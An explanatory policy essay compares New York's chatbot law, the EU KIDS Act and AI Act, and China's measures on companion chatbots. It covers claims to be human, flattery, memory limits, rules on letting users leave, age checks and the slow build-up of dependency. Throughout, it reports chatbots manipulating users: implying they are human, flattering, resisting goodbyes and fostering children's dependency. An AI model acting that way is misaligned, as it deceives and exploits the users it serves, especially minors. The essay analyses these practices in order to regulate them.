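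The AI Act's bans probably don't cover Sam, the bot in version F of the vaccine message. But if a private clinic in New York let Sam chat freely with a 16-year-old, the clinic would break the new law as soon as Sam claimed to have been vaccinated, because that claim suggests Sam is human.

Some of the newer rules still consider effects. Article 8 of China's measures forbids emotional manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions against their own interests. This is close to the AI Act's test, but without the word "significant". The KIDS Act doesn't require actual harm, but an authority would have to show that a design was likely to create dependency. New York's list goes furthest in basing the test on the message alone.

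The law is more certain where a feature is easy to recognise. Anyone can check whether a chatbot claimed to be human, but the law doesn't define "flattery", which is almost as open to dispute as "manipulation". According to *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026), an earlier draft covered flattery only when it took priority over the user's safety, but the final text dropped that condition.

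### When kindness might break the law

The Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation, gives the example of a chatbot telling a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, points out that the remark could be encouragement or prohibited flattery. It may also be a good thing to say to a child who has just disclosed abuse. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, argues that the law could force companies to restrict tutoring and homework tools, and that its vague wording raises free-speech concerns.

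Language models make this problem worse because their replies vary. The law applies to what happens "at any point" in a conversation, so one stray compliment might be a violation even if the company had trained its chatbot not to flatter. Brinsa contrasts this law with California's new one, which generally requires "reasonable measures". That standard is fairer to careful companies, but it makes it easier for a careless company to argue that it complied.

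New York's limit on memory could make a chatbot less safe. In another of the Forum's examples, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot might not be allowed to use what it learned about her allergy to warn her. The KIDS Act avoids this with its safety exception, and New York could adopt a similar one.

A rule about goodbyes, like China's Article 19, would interfere much less with ordinary warmth, because a companion could still be affectionate as long as it let users leave. Such a rule would need an exception, because someone who types "goodbye" may be thinking of suicide. China's measures separately require providers to step in when a user is in danger, but they don't explain how this fits with the requirement to end the chat promptly.

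### Age checks for adults

New York's law protecting minors also affects adults. A company may offer the restricted features only to users it has checked and found not to be minors. Until state regulations set the methods for checking age, a user's own statement counts only if she says she is under 18. Adults who refuse a check may therefore get the version meant for minors.

The law limits how much age checks intrude on users' privacy. Companies must offer more than one method, and at least one must work without a government identity document or let the user stay anonymous to the company. They must normally delete the information right after the check. Even so, an adult who uses a companion because she is ashamed of being lonely may not want to prove her age to it. Checks can also fail. Just Security reports that in China, where apps can require a national identity number, some children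 register with an adult's number.

Protecting children first makes sense, since they have less experience of being manipulated and the law already limits many of their choices. But the tactics also worked in the farewell experiments, where every participant was an adult and the average age was over 40. A rule that let everyone leave freely would protect adults too, and companies could follow it without asking anyone's age.

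### Dependency builds up slowly

A list of features works best when one message is enough to show the problem. Roeingh describes a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed her and promises to always be there. Each remark might seem harmless, but after months of them she may rely on the chatbot instead of other people. The KIDS Act targets this pattern, whereas New York's law would have to treat each remark as a separate violation.

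The KIDS Act would also cover general assistants, which makes sense because children confide in those too. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) cites a June 2026 YouGov survey of French children, in which 14 per cent of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI said they confided in it. China's measures exclude services without continuing emotional interaction, so it is unclear when they would cover a homework helper that becomes a confidant.

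The KIDS Act requires providers to predict dependency before they release a product, but they have little evidence to go on. In a four-week experiment with 981 adults, researchers from MIT and OpenAI found in 2025 that people who used a chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. Because people chose how much to use it, loneliness may have caused some of the heavy use. The case for limiting memory is also uncertain, since people in the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues grew equally close to chatbots whether or not the chatbots had memory.

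Attachment isn't always a problem. A teenager who talks to a companion every night may be avoiding her friends, or she may have none and be getting through a bad year. A provider can't tell which from the hours she spends. It could ask users from time to time whether they are seeing other people less and whether they have tried to cut down and failed. It could also compare warmer and cooler versions of its companion over several months, though deliberately trying to make children dependent would be unethical.

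The KIDS Act would require companies to keep monitoring risks after release, which suits a harm that develops slowly, but it exempts micro and small enterprises from this duty. A small app can still have very attached users, and in China the smaller apps kept running after the largest companies had closed their personas.
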